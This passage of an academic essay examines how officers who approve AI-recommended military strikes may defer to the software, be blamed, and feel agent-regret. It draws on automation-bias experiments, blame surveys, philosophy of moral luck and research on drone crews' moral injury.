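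People deferred to the machine much less often here than in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, although the figures are calculated differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant, whereas the 18.2 per cent covers every round with wrong advice, including those in which the person had already made the same mistake. Even if only half of the public had begun with the right answer, about 36 per cent of those people would have given it up, compared with 58 and 67 per cent in the robot experiments. One plausible reason is that participants here could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas those in the missile task had to rely on memory. If so, an officer who opens the file should resist bad proposals more often than one who sees only a score.

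All these experiments may underestimate how likely real approvers are to accept wrong advice, because wrong advice was common in them and working systems are presumably right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Advice on moral questions

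Whether an aircraft is hostile is a question of fact. People who approve strikes also have to decide whether attacking a real target is worth the civilian deaths it may cause, and an AI adviser can influence that judgment too.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five options for sacrificing soldiers, civilians or some of each. Sacrificing all the soldiers would cause about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million. After their first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose again. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise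 civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

The first piece of advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets paired with a robot and 10 of the 21 paired with a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original choice. When explaining their choices, cadets mentioned outcomes, the duty to protect civilians, their own values and trust in their teammate. These reasons may have been sincere, but many cadets would have ended with a different answer if the researchers had stopped after the first piece of advice.

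Tossell and colleagues had no group of cadets who answered three times without advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds simply because somebody asked again. Every cadet also received the advice in the same order. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is also reasonable. The finding that the robot and the human had similar influence comes from small groups, but Wolff reached a similar conclusion in a dissertation using nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In Wolff's study, advice to respect moral rules influenced people and advice to minimise harm had little effect, whereas the cadets did respond to advice to minimise deaths.

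People may also turn to AI because it makes a selfish choice easier. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, who acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants decided how much money to give someone else. Those who involved an AI gave less, and those who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. This correlation could also arise if people who had used the AI then assigned it responsibility to feel better.

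Unlike the duty officer, these participants chose whether to bring in an AI. The results may apply better to her commander, who decided that software should nominate targets and may find the software's involvement convenient when something goes wrong.

### Whom other people blame

Other people's blame can also affect an approver, whatever she feels herself. The philosopher John Danaher predicted that machines would create a "retribution gap", in which people want to blame and punish somebody for a harm although nobody deserves it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tested this with a story based on one from Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Half of the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest that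 it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. All 307 participants (103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) rated how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible.

Readers considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and close to it in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI, though less responsible than a human pilot who committed the crime. The average rating for pilot and general together didn't differ significantly between the two versions. People seem to have wanted to assign about the same total responsibility in both, and when there was no human pilot, they gave some of his share to the general and the rest to the AI.

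Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps will think that these readers blamed the general unfairly, while sceptics will think that they were right to blame him. Almost all philosophers in both groups would agree that it is a mistake to hold the AI morally responsible. But the questionnaire asked readers to rate the AI, and some may have picked a middling number without believing that a machine can deserve blame. Kneer and Christen tried to stop readers from confusing moral with causal responsibility by asking about causal responsibility separately. They used only one story, which involved a deliberate war crime and had no character who approved the AI's choice.

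*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract from 2026, reports two experiments that do include an approver. The 780 participants read versions of a story in which a hospital's AI system wrongly classes a patient as low priority and the patient dies. They then rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

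In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene in them, or had no part once the system was running. People rated her very similarly in the first two versions and very differently in the third, presumably because they blamed her much less there. The participants seem to have cared little about the careful military distinction between a person in the loop, who must authorise a decision, and a person on the loop, who can intervene in it. On this evidence, the officer watching six countdowns could expect about as much blame as an officer who had pressed "approve".

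The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the system. The good versions responded to the reasons that mattered to the people in charge, and at least one person understood their abilities and limits. The bad versions failed these requirements. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system was bad, but their rating of the nurse's responsibility hardly changed.

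A moral crumple zone could form this way without anyone planning it. If observers blame the designers too but blame the operator no less, an approver can't count on the public to excuse her when the system is bad. That would be unfair if she had no way to catch the mistake.

The public cares about keeping people involved in decisions to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US, China and Germany, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey didn't measure blame, but together with the hospital experiments it suggests that an army can gain public approval by adding a human approver, who will then take much of the blame even if the system is badly designed.

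### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Laboratory volunteers know that nobody has died, but some evidence about real drone crews is consistent with the drone experiment. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026), a review of research on drone crews' mental health, compares crews who select targets and carry out strikes with crews who only watch, though both see people die. Preliminary evidence suggests that the crews who strike have more moral distress and burnout, although rates of post-traumatic stress disorder may not differ. They also report guilt over killing, while those who watch describe helplessness at being unable to intervene. An approver's role is between the two, because she authorises a strike on a target that she did not select.

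Psychologists could measure how responsible each officer feels. They might find, for example, that the unhurried officer rates her responsibility at 2 out of 7 while the unlucky officer gives a 6, and that a redesigned screen would raise the unhurried officer's rating to 5. Such results would help a commander, especially if officers who felt more responsible also checked more carefully.

But he couldn't learn from them whether either officer was right. The unhurried officer's 2 is too low because she had forty minutes and didn't open the images, and a researcher who knew only her rating couldn't discover that. Averaging the ratings of a thousand officers in her position wouldn't help, since they might all be making the same excuse. The unlucky officer's 6 is more puzzling. She checked everything, and nobody thinks she is to blame. If she feels terrible anyway, she may be confused about what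 she did, or she may be responding correctly to something other than fault.

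## Agent-regret and how it differs from a bystander's regret

### The lorry driver

The lorry driver in Williams's essay "Moral Luck" is the best-known example of someone who feels terrible about a death without being to blame for it. He was driving carefully when a child ran out in front of him, and he couldn't stop in time. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) traces the modern debate about luck and morality to a symposium that Williams and Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Nagel was mainly interested in people who are already to blame, such as two drunk drivers who take the same risk, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. He asked whether bad luck makes the driver who kills more blameworthy than the other. Williams's lorry driver isn't to blame, so if his feelings are justified, something other than blame must justify them.

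Williams imagines a passenger in the cab who saw the same accident as the driver. Both wish the child had lived, but Williams expects the driver to feel something that the passenger doesn't. The driver's friends will try to comfort him by bringing him closer to the passenger's position, and Williams thinks they are right to try, though they would have doubts about a driver who reached that position too easily.

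The driver's feeling is agent-regret. Regret in general involves only the thought that it would have been much better if things had been otherwise. Agent-regret is narrower:

- Its subject is the person who acted. Nobody else can feel it, although Williams extends it to actions in which someone regards himself as a participant.
- Its object is the person's own act. The driver regrets that he killed the child as well as that the child died, and he dwells on how he might have acted differently.
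- Its expression is a wish to make amends, or at least to do something that symbolises amends.

Williams says people can feel agent-regret about almost anything they caused by doing something intentionally, even if they did not intend the harm. The driver meant to drive down that road, and by doing so he killed a child.

Williams also offers a test, which is whether the agent's unease would be settled if an insurance company compensated the victim and someone else had paid the premiums. If so, he has been looking at his act from outside, as if anyone might have done it. Wojtowicz (2018), in *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, gives the example of Maddie, who smashes her friend Zack's vase through no fault of her own. She might say it's a shame that the vase got broken and think no more about it once the insurer has paid, as another friend of Zack's could. Or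 she might say she is sorry that she broke it and still want to do something for Zack after the money arrives. Only the second reaction expresses agent-regret.

Money can replace some vases but not a child. Williams says that sometimes nothing the agent could do would be appropriate, and the agent is left with only the painful wish to make amends.

### Bystander regret, guilt, remorse and shame

The driver feels agent-regret, while his passenger feels bystander regret. The passenger may be more upset, but he can't think "I killed that child". Williams allows one exception, for a passenger who comes to believe that he could have prevented the accident, perhaps by shouting a warning, because he has started to think like an agent.

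Guilt involves fault. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone can feel guilty for driving drunk, as Wojtowicz notes in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, but he has no death to regret. The careful lorry driver has killed someone without being at fault. If he wrongly believed he had been speeding, Wojtowicz would say he felt guilt, though he had no reason to.

Remorse also involves fault. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as recognising that one chose badly when one should have known better, and accepting an obligation to apologise or make amends. A driver who was reading a text message when the child ran out should feel remorse. Sussman thinks remorse and guilt differ mainly in emphasis, since a remorseful person concentrates on the wrong they did and a guilty person on themselves and what they deserve. Williams complained that philosophers often recognised only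 two feelings, a spectator's regret and remorse for one's own voluntary acts, which left no name for what the careful driver feels.

Shame is about what a person is like. Suppose the careful driver stops, sees the child in the road, and his first thought is about losing his job. He may be ashamed of that thought, though it harmed nobody. He could also regret killing the child without thinking any less of himself.

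The philosopher Daniel Jacobson objects that guilt, shame, sorrow and anger all involve the thought that things would have been better otherwise, so this thought can't distinguish regret from the rest. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* replies that most of these feelings have typical thoughts of their own. An ashamed person thinks "I degraded myself", while an angry person is more likely to think about harming somebody. The paper also accepts that a thought alone is not enough, because regret has to hurt, if only slightly.

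Agent-regret can also follow a deliberate choice. In another of Williams's stories, an explorer called Jim must either shoot one innocent hostage or stand by while soldiers kill twenty. If he shoots the one, he may always believe that he chose correctly, but he will still regret what he did. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* suggests that his conscience will trouble him in a way that the lorry driver's will not, because he knowingly acted against his values. The paper calls this feeling "compunction", a term taken from the philosopher Richard Hare. Jim can also resent the soldiers for putting him in that position.

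### What complete detachment would cost

A very clear-headed driver might decide to leave all this to the insurers. He controlled his driving, which was faultless, and he could regard the rest as something that happened in the world. Williams thought that never feeling agent-regret towards anyone would be "a kind of insanity". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people have done always depends partly on things they didn't intend or control.
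2. Their sense of who they are depends partly on what they have done.
3. So people who detached themselves from every unintended part of their actions could not keep their identity and character as agents.

A man may be proud of having taught his daughter to swim. He meant to teach her, but he also needed a warm summer and a child who wasn't afraid of the water. If he disowned everything that luck helped bring about, he would lose this along with his accidents and have little left except his intentions. Williams's own example is Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing it was his father. In Sophocles's *Oedipus at Colonus*, Oedipus says that he did not do it. Williams asks whether we would want an idea of agency that made this simply true.

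The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner disagrees. He thinks that people can admit to something they did, say that they are "no longer in it", and still keep their character. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* asks how you would feel if someone who had gravely harmed you said this. You would probably be appalled, but your reaction shows only that victims want regret from those who harmed them, not that the person Bittner describes has lost anything. The paper argues more convincingly that people who have really changed usually regret their past acts more, because they now reject them.

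Some detachment is clearly harmless. Wojtowicz describes a grandfather, Arnold, who killed a tree as a boy by carving into it. He now regrets this as a silly thing for a child to do, exactly as he regrets the similar carving his grandson has just done. Few people would think Arnold was missing something. Williams accepted that people can reasonably view some of their acts from outside, and that agent-regret can become excessive and self-punishing. His argument is most convincing against someone who takes Arnold's attitude to everything they did not intend. It doesn't establish how much the lorry driver ought to feel, or for how long.

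A real case suggests what can go wrong when other people encourage detachment. Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* discusses a woman whom a *New Yorker* article called Patricia. The sun blinded her while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. Friends cooked and cleaned for her and kept telling her that it was "just an accident", which she couldn't stand. "I hit him, I took his life," she told the reporter. She wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her away.

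Wojtowicz suggests that Patricia's friends made her feel as though she had not really done anything, whereas in prison she would at least have been treated as someone who had. He doesn't think she should have gone to prison, because punishment would have falsely marked her as a wrongdoer. She was not a murderer, but she had killed someone, and he thinks her friends needed to acknowledge that without letting it overshadow the rest of her life.

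Her case is a less clear example of agent-regret than the lorry driver's. She said that in a sense both she and the motorcyclist were to blame, and his family took her to court, though Wojtowicz stipulates that she was faultless. So some of what she felt may have been guilt, but guilt alone wouldn't explain why the word "accident" made her so angry.

### Whether a feeling that others shouldn't share can be rational

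If the lorry driver did nothing wrong, other people shouldn't blame him. Yet Sussman reads Williams as expecting the driver to do something like blame himself, and to ask for forgiveness he doesn't need. Sussman finds this paradoxical because the driver and the bystanders may believe the same things about the accident, so the driver seems to have no more reason for blame than they do.

Perhaps the driver is really feeling something else. Sussman considers several possibilities:

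- The driver may wish that somebody else had been driving. But his sister could wish that for him too, so it isn't a feeling that only the agent can have.
- He may think it fair to pay for the harm, since he chose to take the risk of driving. An insurer could pay instead.
- He may suspect that he was at fault after all, because people are poor judges of their own conduct. In that case he feels a version of remorse, which should fade once somebody impartial has cleared him.
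- He may accept the parents' blame because they are grieving and it would be cruel to argue with them. This gives him a reason to keep quiet, whatever he feels.

Sussman thinks considerations like these would explain why people distrust a driver who feels nothing, even if agent-regret were irrational. But he concludes that agent-regret can be rational because of a relationship he calls blameless antagonism, in which bad luck briefly makes the driver and the child enemies. As the lorry approaches, the driver is a threat to the child. Sussman argues that another motorist could be entitled to ram the lorry to save her, although its driver has done nothing wrong, and that the driver could be entitled to defend himself.

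Afterwards, the driver and the parents need to acknowledge together that this is over. People have no special ritual for this, so they borrow the ritual of apology and forgiveness. The driver asks for forgiveness, expecting the parents to say that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares this to eating at an expensive restaurant with his much richer father. Sussman always offers to pay and his father always refuses, but the offer is genuine because he would pay if his father accepted.

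This account explains why accidental benefits are different. Someone who benefits another person by accident was never that person's enemy, so they have no peace to make. If you stop a child to ask for directions and happen to keep her from being run over, you may be glad, but you can't expect her parents to be as grateful as if you had meant to save her.

This account explains less well why the driver lies awake. Suppose the child had no family and nobody came forward on her behalf. The driver would have no one to make peace with, but he would presumably still wish he hadn't killed her. Sussman says that once there is no hope of reconciliation, agent-regret can turn into ordinary personal regret. Williams seems closer to the truth, since he expected the wish to make amends to persist even after any chance of making them was gone.

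The paradox depends on treating agent-regret as a kind of blame, and Wojtowicz denies that it is one. He thinks the driver can quickly satisfy himself that he was driving safely and still feel differently from a bystander. Grief is similar. A widow and her neighbour may agree about every fact of her husband's death, but the neighbour needn't grieve as she does, because one of those facts is that he was her husband. The driver and the passenger also agree about every fact, including that the driver killed the child, and this fact can matter differently to each of them without contradiction.

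The philosopher Jordan MacKenzie suggests that the driver respond to his feeling by accepting the role of the "bad guy" for a time. The parents may find it easier to be angry with a person, and later forgive him, than to come to terms with an unfair universe, and the role gives the driver a way to move forward too. Wojtowicz objects that the driver would have to repent of perfectly acceptable conduct, and that the parents might come to see him as careless or malicious. He would prefer the driver to explain what happened, apologise without confessing to a wrong, and try to repair what he can. Those who believe in strict answerability would also ask the driver to account for the death. After smaller accidents, repair can be simple. Someone who breaks your fishing rod might mend it, or take you hiking if you mainly fished to be outdoors.

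### Regretting the killing but not the death

Wojtowicz argues that people can feel agent-regret without regretting the outcome. Most philosophers have assumed instead that the driver regrets killing the child because he regrets that the child died. In Wojtowicz's example, a fair lottery selects a rifleman for a firing squad. The rifleman believes that the convict deserves to die, and would have been content for another squad to shoot him. Afterwards he still thinks the death was right, but regrets being one of those who killed the man.

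Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank or a wax bullet without telling anyone who has it, so each rifleman can persuade himself that he didn't fire a fatal shot. Wojtowicz argues that this practice makes sense only if riflemen might regret their own part in an execution, since the convict dies either way.

His other example is closer to the original story. A driver who hates a man and has often wished him dead runs him over entirely by accident. He is glad that the man is dead but horrified that he killed him. Wojtowicz suggests that such people may care about what their actions make them. The rifleman and this driver are both now killers, and they can think it is bad to be a killer without thinking that this particular death was bad.

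Julie Tannenbaum has described the worry that agent-regret is self-absorbed because it makes the driver care about his involvement in the death instead of about the child. Wojtowicz replies that he can care about both, and that if he thinks too little about the child, the problem is his priorities and not agent-regret in general. That seems right, and most drivers who kill a child presumably regret both the death and their part in it.

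Tannenbaum argues that the driver met all his moral obligations but did not live up to his moral values, because he values children's lives and has ended one. The passenger may value them just as much, but he hasn't killed anybody. Her account makes agent-regret a moral feeling and explains why it belongs to the driver. Sussman objects that views of this kind turn agent-regret into disappointment with oneself, which leaves out the victims.

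It is also odd to say that a careful driver failed to live up to his concern for children, because he showed that concern by driving carefully. Tannenbaum's explanation works better if living up to a value means protecting what one cares about, not just trying to.

Philosophers also disagree about which thought is central to agent-regret. In *Reasons for Regret*, Grgić (2023) argues against Williams that it is "how much better if I had done otherwise", rather than "if it had been otherwise". Grgić applies this thought to accidents as well as deliberate acts, and holds that by feeling agent-regret, people mark out which actions they regard as their own. Williams also said that agent-regret focuses on how one might have acted differently, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

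The careful driver can have Grgić's thought, because he could have taken another road even though he had no reason to drive differently. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* points out that if he thinks "if only the lorry had broken down this morning", his regret is no different from a spectator's. Jim is a harder case for Grgić because Jim doesn't believe that it would have been better to let twenty people die. His thought is closer to "if only I hadn't had to do that".

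### Where a person's agency ends

Some effects of an action are too remote for agent-regret. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* limits agent-regret to outcomes that the person played a decisive part in causing. Buying a losing lottery ticket is an action, but the buyer has no influence on the draw, so their regret at losing isn't agent-regret.

The boundary also depends on how people describe what happened. Williams discusses a javelin thrower who kills someone running into the javelin's path. Wojtowicz reads the thrower as regretting what the runner did, not his own throw. The child also ran into the lorry's path, so the difference may be that people expect drivers to watch for children but expect runners to keep away from javelins.

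The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a person is generally no longer responsible for a harm if a later agent intervenes. Wojtowicz uses this principle to mark one limit of agency. If Patricia had only injured the motorcyclist, and a malicious bystander had then stabbed him to death, the bystander would be responsible for the death. Patricia could still regret injuring the motorcyclist, but she would not have killed him. The case is less clear if he had instead died because a surgeon made an honest mistake while treating his injuries, since he would have needed surgery only because of her.

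A later agent's act doesn't always break the connection between an earlier agent and the outcome. *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret* (2024) discusses Saba Bazargan-Forward's view that agency consists of deciding what to do and acting on that decision, and that different people can do each. Suppose the owner of a dam decides to release water, her employee turns the wheel, and a walker drowns downstream. The employee was carrying out the owner's decision, so she can hardly say that his act broke her connection to the death. Both could feel agent-regret.

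Philosophers disagree about whether agent-regret is appropriate when someone blamelessly fails to act. Wojtowicz thinks his account of agent-regret should extend to omissions. Sussman thinks blameless omissions seldom justify it, because other people are seldom entitled to force someone to act. He makes an exception for a doctor who refuses to treat a patient because of a reasonable but mistaken belief that the patient is faking an illness. If the patient dies, Sussman thinks agent-regret is appropriate, because others might have been entitled to make the doctor help.

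People can also feel implicated in something they had no part in. In *Feeling Responsible*, Ferguson (2024) describes a high-school student, Martha, who learns in history class about the US atomic bombings of Japan. Her parents then tell her that her late grandfather was an engineer on the project that built the bombs. This disturbs her further, although these events happened long before she was born. Ferguson calls her feeling social-regret. A person who feels it typically knows that a harm occurred, who did it, and that they are connected with that person.

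Martha can't have agent-regret, because nothing she did contributed to the bombings. Ferguson also thinks guilt is the wrong feeling for her. Some philosophers believe members of a group can feel guilty for what they did together, but she could not have acted with her grandfather. Social-regret may lead her to ask what her relationship to him means and whether she should do anything about the bombings, though Ferguson doesn't claim that feeling it proves she owes anyone anything.

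The connection must be purely social. Ferguson contrasts an athlete who discovers that her teammates have been doping with someone who buys cocaine. The athlete is connected to the cheating only by being on the team, whereas violence in the drug trade is a predictable result of buying cocaine.

The father whose daughter kicked a ball through the greenhouse may be in a position more like Martha's than the lorry driver's, because he is apologising for something his child did. Sussman thinks parents in such cases feel something closer to a mixture of shame and a sense of being a guarantor for someone else.

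### Conditions for agent-regret

A person's regret over a harm is agent-regret, and fits their situation, if it meets these conditions:

1. They did something intentionally, or took part in what others did, and they know that the act was theirs. Someone connected to the harm only through another person may feel social-regret instead.
2. Their act played a decisive part in causing the harm. Usually they can truthfully think that it would not have happened if they had acted otherwise. If they only failed to prevent it, Sussman would ask whether others could have been entitled to make them act.
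3. No later agent intervened between their act and the harm, other than someone carrying out what they had decided.
4. They regret having done it, whether or not they also regret the outcome.
5. They want to make amends themselves, and a payment from an insurer would not settle the matter for them.

They don't have to have been at fault. If they were, guilt or remorse is also appropriate.

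## Who can feel agent-regret over a death an AI recommended

The duty officer's story leaves out how she felt about the nine deaths. If she was indifferent, she had no agent-regret, but agent-regret might still have been the right response to what she had done. That depends on whether the act was hers, whether it caused the deaths, whether somebody else intervened, and what role the software played.

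### Instrument, intervening agent or adviser

The software may simply be an instrument. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons had already moved soldiers further from the people they kill, and that AI speeds up this trend without fundamentally changing the morality that governs it. On this view, the strike is entirely the act of the officer who approves it. She should regret it as the lorry driver would regret killing the child if his brakes had failed. The brake failure would explain the accident, but he would still have killed the child. The comparison is imperfect because brakes don't recommend actions, and without the software's recommendation the officer might never have thought about this building.

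A later agent weakens someone's tie to a death by acting after them, as the malicious bystander did when he stabbed the injured motorcyclist. The duty officer's software finished its work before she approved, so if anyone intervened, it was the officer. Others still see the machine as an agent that comes between the person and the death. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, examines the argument that autonomous weapons replace human agency with artificial agency. If the officer saw the software as an agent, she might think "it killed them", and her regret would become more like a bystander's.

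This view suits a commander who launches a weapon that later picks its own targets, but even he may still be connected to the deaths. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, imagines a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while its owner is riding in it. He expects the owner to feel responsible, although the car made the decision. That seems right because the owner, unlike the passenger in the lorry, set the car going. Alexander, a US Navy officer, also notes that bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held something like funerals for them. He thinks such attachments could lead soldiers to feel responsible for what a machine does. But a soldier who thinks of the robot as a teammate could also blame it instead of himself.

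The software may also be like an adviser. A surgeon who relies on a pathologist's mislabelled sample can regret having operated, and the pathologist can regret having misled her. An act done on advice still belongs to the person who decided on it. This comparison fits the approving officer best, because she received a proposal and could have refused it. When a human adviser is wrong, both the adviser and the person advised can feel agent-regret. Software can't think "I recommended this", so only the officer can feel it, unless an engineer has that thought instead.

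### What each officer can truthfully think

The unlucky officer can think "I did this". She approved the strike, the families would have lived if she had refused, and the pilot was carrying out her decision. She is much like the lorry driver, except that he only meant to drive down a road and she meant to destroy a building, so she can regard the civilian deaths as an accident, but not the violence. She also can't attribute what happened to the families, as the javelin thrower might attribute it to the runner, because they had already moved in when she approved the strike and could not have known that anyone was about to bomb the house.

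The unhurried officer can also truthfully say "I did this" and feel agent-regret about the nine people killed, but she should also feel guilty about not opening the images. She would have reason to feel that guilt even if the building had been full of rockets, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has reason to feel guilty about driving drunk.

Agent-regret fits the rushed officer even though eight seconds with a map gave her almost no chance to judge. It doesn't require a judgment about the harm, just as the lorry driver made none about the child. The officer approved the strike and it killed people, so she can fittingly think "I did this", not only "this happened", and be angry at whoever gave her eight seconds.

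Suppose, though, that rejected proposals go to another officer who approves nearly everything. The rushed officer then can't think that the families would have lived if she had refused. A rifleman in a firing squad can't think that about the convict either, but he can still regret being one of those who shot him.

The fitting thought for the officer with the six countdowns is "I let this happen". Sussman doubts that blameless omissions usually justify agent-regret, but his exception for the doctor who wrongly refuses treatment seems to cover her, since a superior who had known about the children would have been entitled to make her stop the countdown. If she looked at the building and decided not to interrupt, letting the countdown run was very close to approving it. If the countdown reached zero while she was checking another one, she is more like the passenger who thinks he could have shouted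 a warning.

### The commander, the engineer and the analyst

What the commander should think depends on how much he left the officer to decide. He left the rushed officer almost nothing to decide, so he can think "I did this", meaning he had buildings bombed that nobody had checked. He can think the same about the countdowns, because he chose a mode in which strikes went ahead without approval.

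The unhurried officer had everything she needed, and his arrangements led to the deaths only through her neglect. If he knew that reviewers rarely opened the files, he let this happen. If he had no reason to suspect it, or if the officer was the unlucky one, it is closer to the truth to say that "this happened." He may not accept that, since Alexander observes that a company commander feels a moral burden when one of his Marines breaks the laws of war, even though the Marine acted on his own.

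Suppose an engineer taught the software to treat night deliveries as a sign of a weapons store, and the software listed the building for that reason. She can certainly think "I did this" about the mistaken proposal. Whether she can think it about the deaths depends on which officer approved the proposal. The unhurried officer could have caught the mistake but freely chose not to look, which weakens the engineer's tie to the deaths. Her tie is stronger if the rushed officer approved it, because that officer had no chance to catch the mistake.

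Many engineers can't trace their contribution even that far. A hundred people may have worked on the software, and the engineer who improved its maps may never learn whether the improvement affected this strike. He would be claiming too much if he said "I did this," but he can't describe the death as something that merely happened, because he helped build the software.

An analyst who watches the strike on a video feed, with no part in it, can think only "this happened". He may be more upset than anyone else, because he saw it. If he had noticed washing on a line that morning and assumed that somebody else had reported it, his thought would change to "I let this happen". The analyst who answered the unlucky officer's questions took part in the decision, so he can feel agent-regret as a participant.

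### Moral entanglement

Trystan Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, calls the position of an engineer who helped to build the AI system "moral entanglement". The argument starts from parents' duty to put things right when their child does harm, as in the greenhouse accident. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

Goetze says the parents are morally entangled with what the child did. People are morally entangled when it is unclear where their own agency ends and that of someone or something else begins. The child acts for himself, but his parents' choices helped to make him who he is. Entanglement gives people reasons to take on some of a guilty person's duties, such as apologising, explaining and making amends. These reasons are stronger when the connection is more central to the person's identity. A parent usually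 has an obligation to respond, whereas a citizen whose country commits a crime may have only some reason to. Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, separates three things that people call taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Someone can assume and fulfil obligations without accepting fault.

Developers are entangled with an autonomous system because they choose its training data, set its goals and decide when its training is finished. Goetze argues that developers whose drone kills a child owe those harmed a response, even if nobody is to blame. They might apologise, explain what happened and change the system, or perhaps drop their military contracts. He says the same of the military personnel and politicians who authorised the drone's use.

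This describes the engineer well. She regrets what a thing she helped to make has done, somewhat as a parent regrets what a child has done. One problem is that if the tie depends on identity, an engineer who regards the work as just a job would have weaker reasons to respond than a colleague who lives for it, although both wrote the same amount of code. Goetze could reply that their profession gives both of them duties, but those duties wouldn't depend on how much each of them cares about the profession. It would be better to measure the tie by what each contributed.

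Entanglement fits the approver less well, because she approved the strike herself rather than having to answer for another being's behaviour. Goetze does count Williams's lorry driver as entangled with a past version of himself, because the driver wonders what he might have done differently. But the driver knows that he was the one driving. An approver who apologised for "what the system did", as a parent apologises for a child, would leave out her own part. Entanglement better describes her relation to the software's selection of the building, which she adopted but didn't make. It also suits the officer with the countdowns, who was supervising a system that acted without her.

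### What soldiers and drone crews report

People may not have the thought that philosophers say is fitting. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009 as a platoon leader in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. His unit had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two US Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos remembers his stomach dropping and immediately telling his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

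He was an approver of a kind, because other people had found the target and he gave permission. His sources all agreed, so he seems rather like the unlucky officer. He didn't think that the snipers' mistake made the decision theirs. But no AI was involved, and he reports no deaths. He knew and trusted his advisers and was with them on the mountain. Officers also learn to claim responsibility for what their units do, so his words to his commander may have expressed his training as well as his feelings. He was writing seventeen years later, to argue against letting machines make lethal decisions. His account shows that a person can respond this way after approving what others proposed, but it doesn't show that an officer would do so after accepting a score on a screen.

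Drone crews are somewhat closer to her position. They work from far away and usually carry out strikes that somebody more senior has authorised. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017), by a drone pilot and a counsellor who worked with crews, describes a pilot who waited for hours until the target had walked away from his child. The strike spared the child, who then came back to his father's body. The pilot was so affected that he asked for another crew to take over. Nobody had made a mistake, and he may well have thought the strike was right. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* points out that people who kill may judge a killing differently from those who consider it permissible.

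Blair and House also say that crews suffer much less trauma if they know enough about the target to agree with the reasons for the strike. If so, an approver who can study the file may cope better than one who can't. But this is the impression of two practitioners who did not measure the effect, and they were writing largely about strikes on known enemies. A crew that agreed with the reasons for a strike and then learned it had killed two families might feel worse for having agreed.

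Researchers often study such experiences as moral injury, which Alexander explains as damage to a person's conscience from committing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their values. Unlike moral injury, agent-regret can't come from witnessing alone. Alexander says the only evidence about new military technology and moral distress comes from drone crews, so little is known about people who approve a program's targets.

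Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, surveyed about 370 people who work with drones. They compared moral injury with how often people had experienced 16 types of combat event remotely. Moral injury was linked especially strongly to events that involved non-combatants and events that evoked a sense of responsibility. These links were strongest for the part of moral injury that concerns witnessing wrongs. These are correlations, and people who are already distressed may remember events differently. The questionnaire also has questions about transgressions and betrayals. An officer who believed she had done nothing wrong could truthfully report no transgression of her own, however much she regretted the deaths, so a survey of this kind could miss agent-regret in blameless people.

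Other evidence suggests that many crews cope well, although a person can regret a death for life without having a mental disorder. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) tested 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes, in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were below the levels used for diagnosis. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites a large study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within two years, compared with a typical 10 to 18 per cent of deployed combat troops.

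Distance may also weaken the feeling. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) asked students to operate a machine that supposedly crushed ladybugs but only made a noise. Some sat beside the machine, and others watched it by video link from another room. Among the 205 who believed the story, the remote group reported less negative emotion, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale against 5.91 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many insects they chose to kill.

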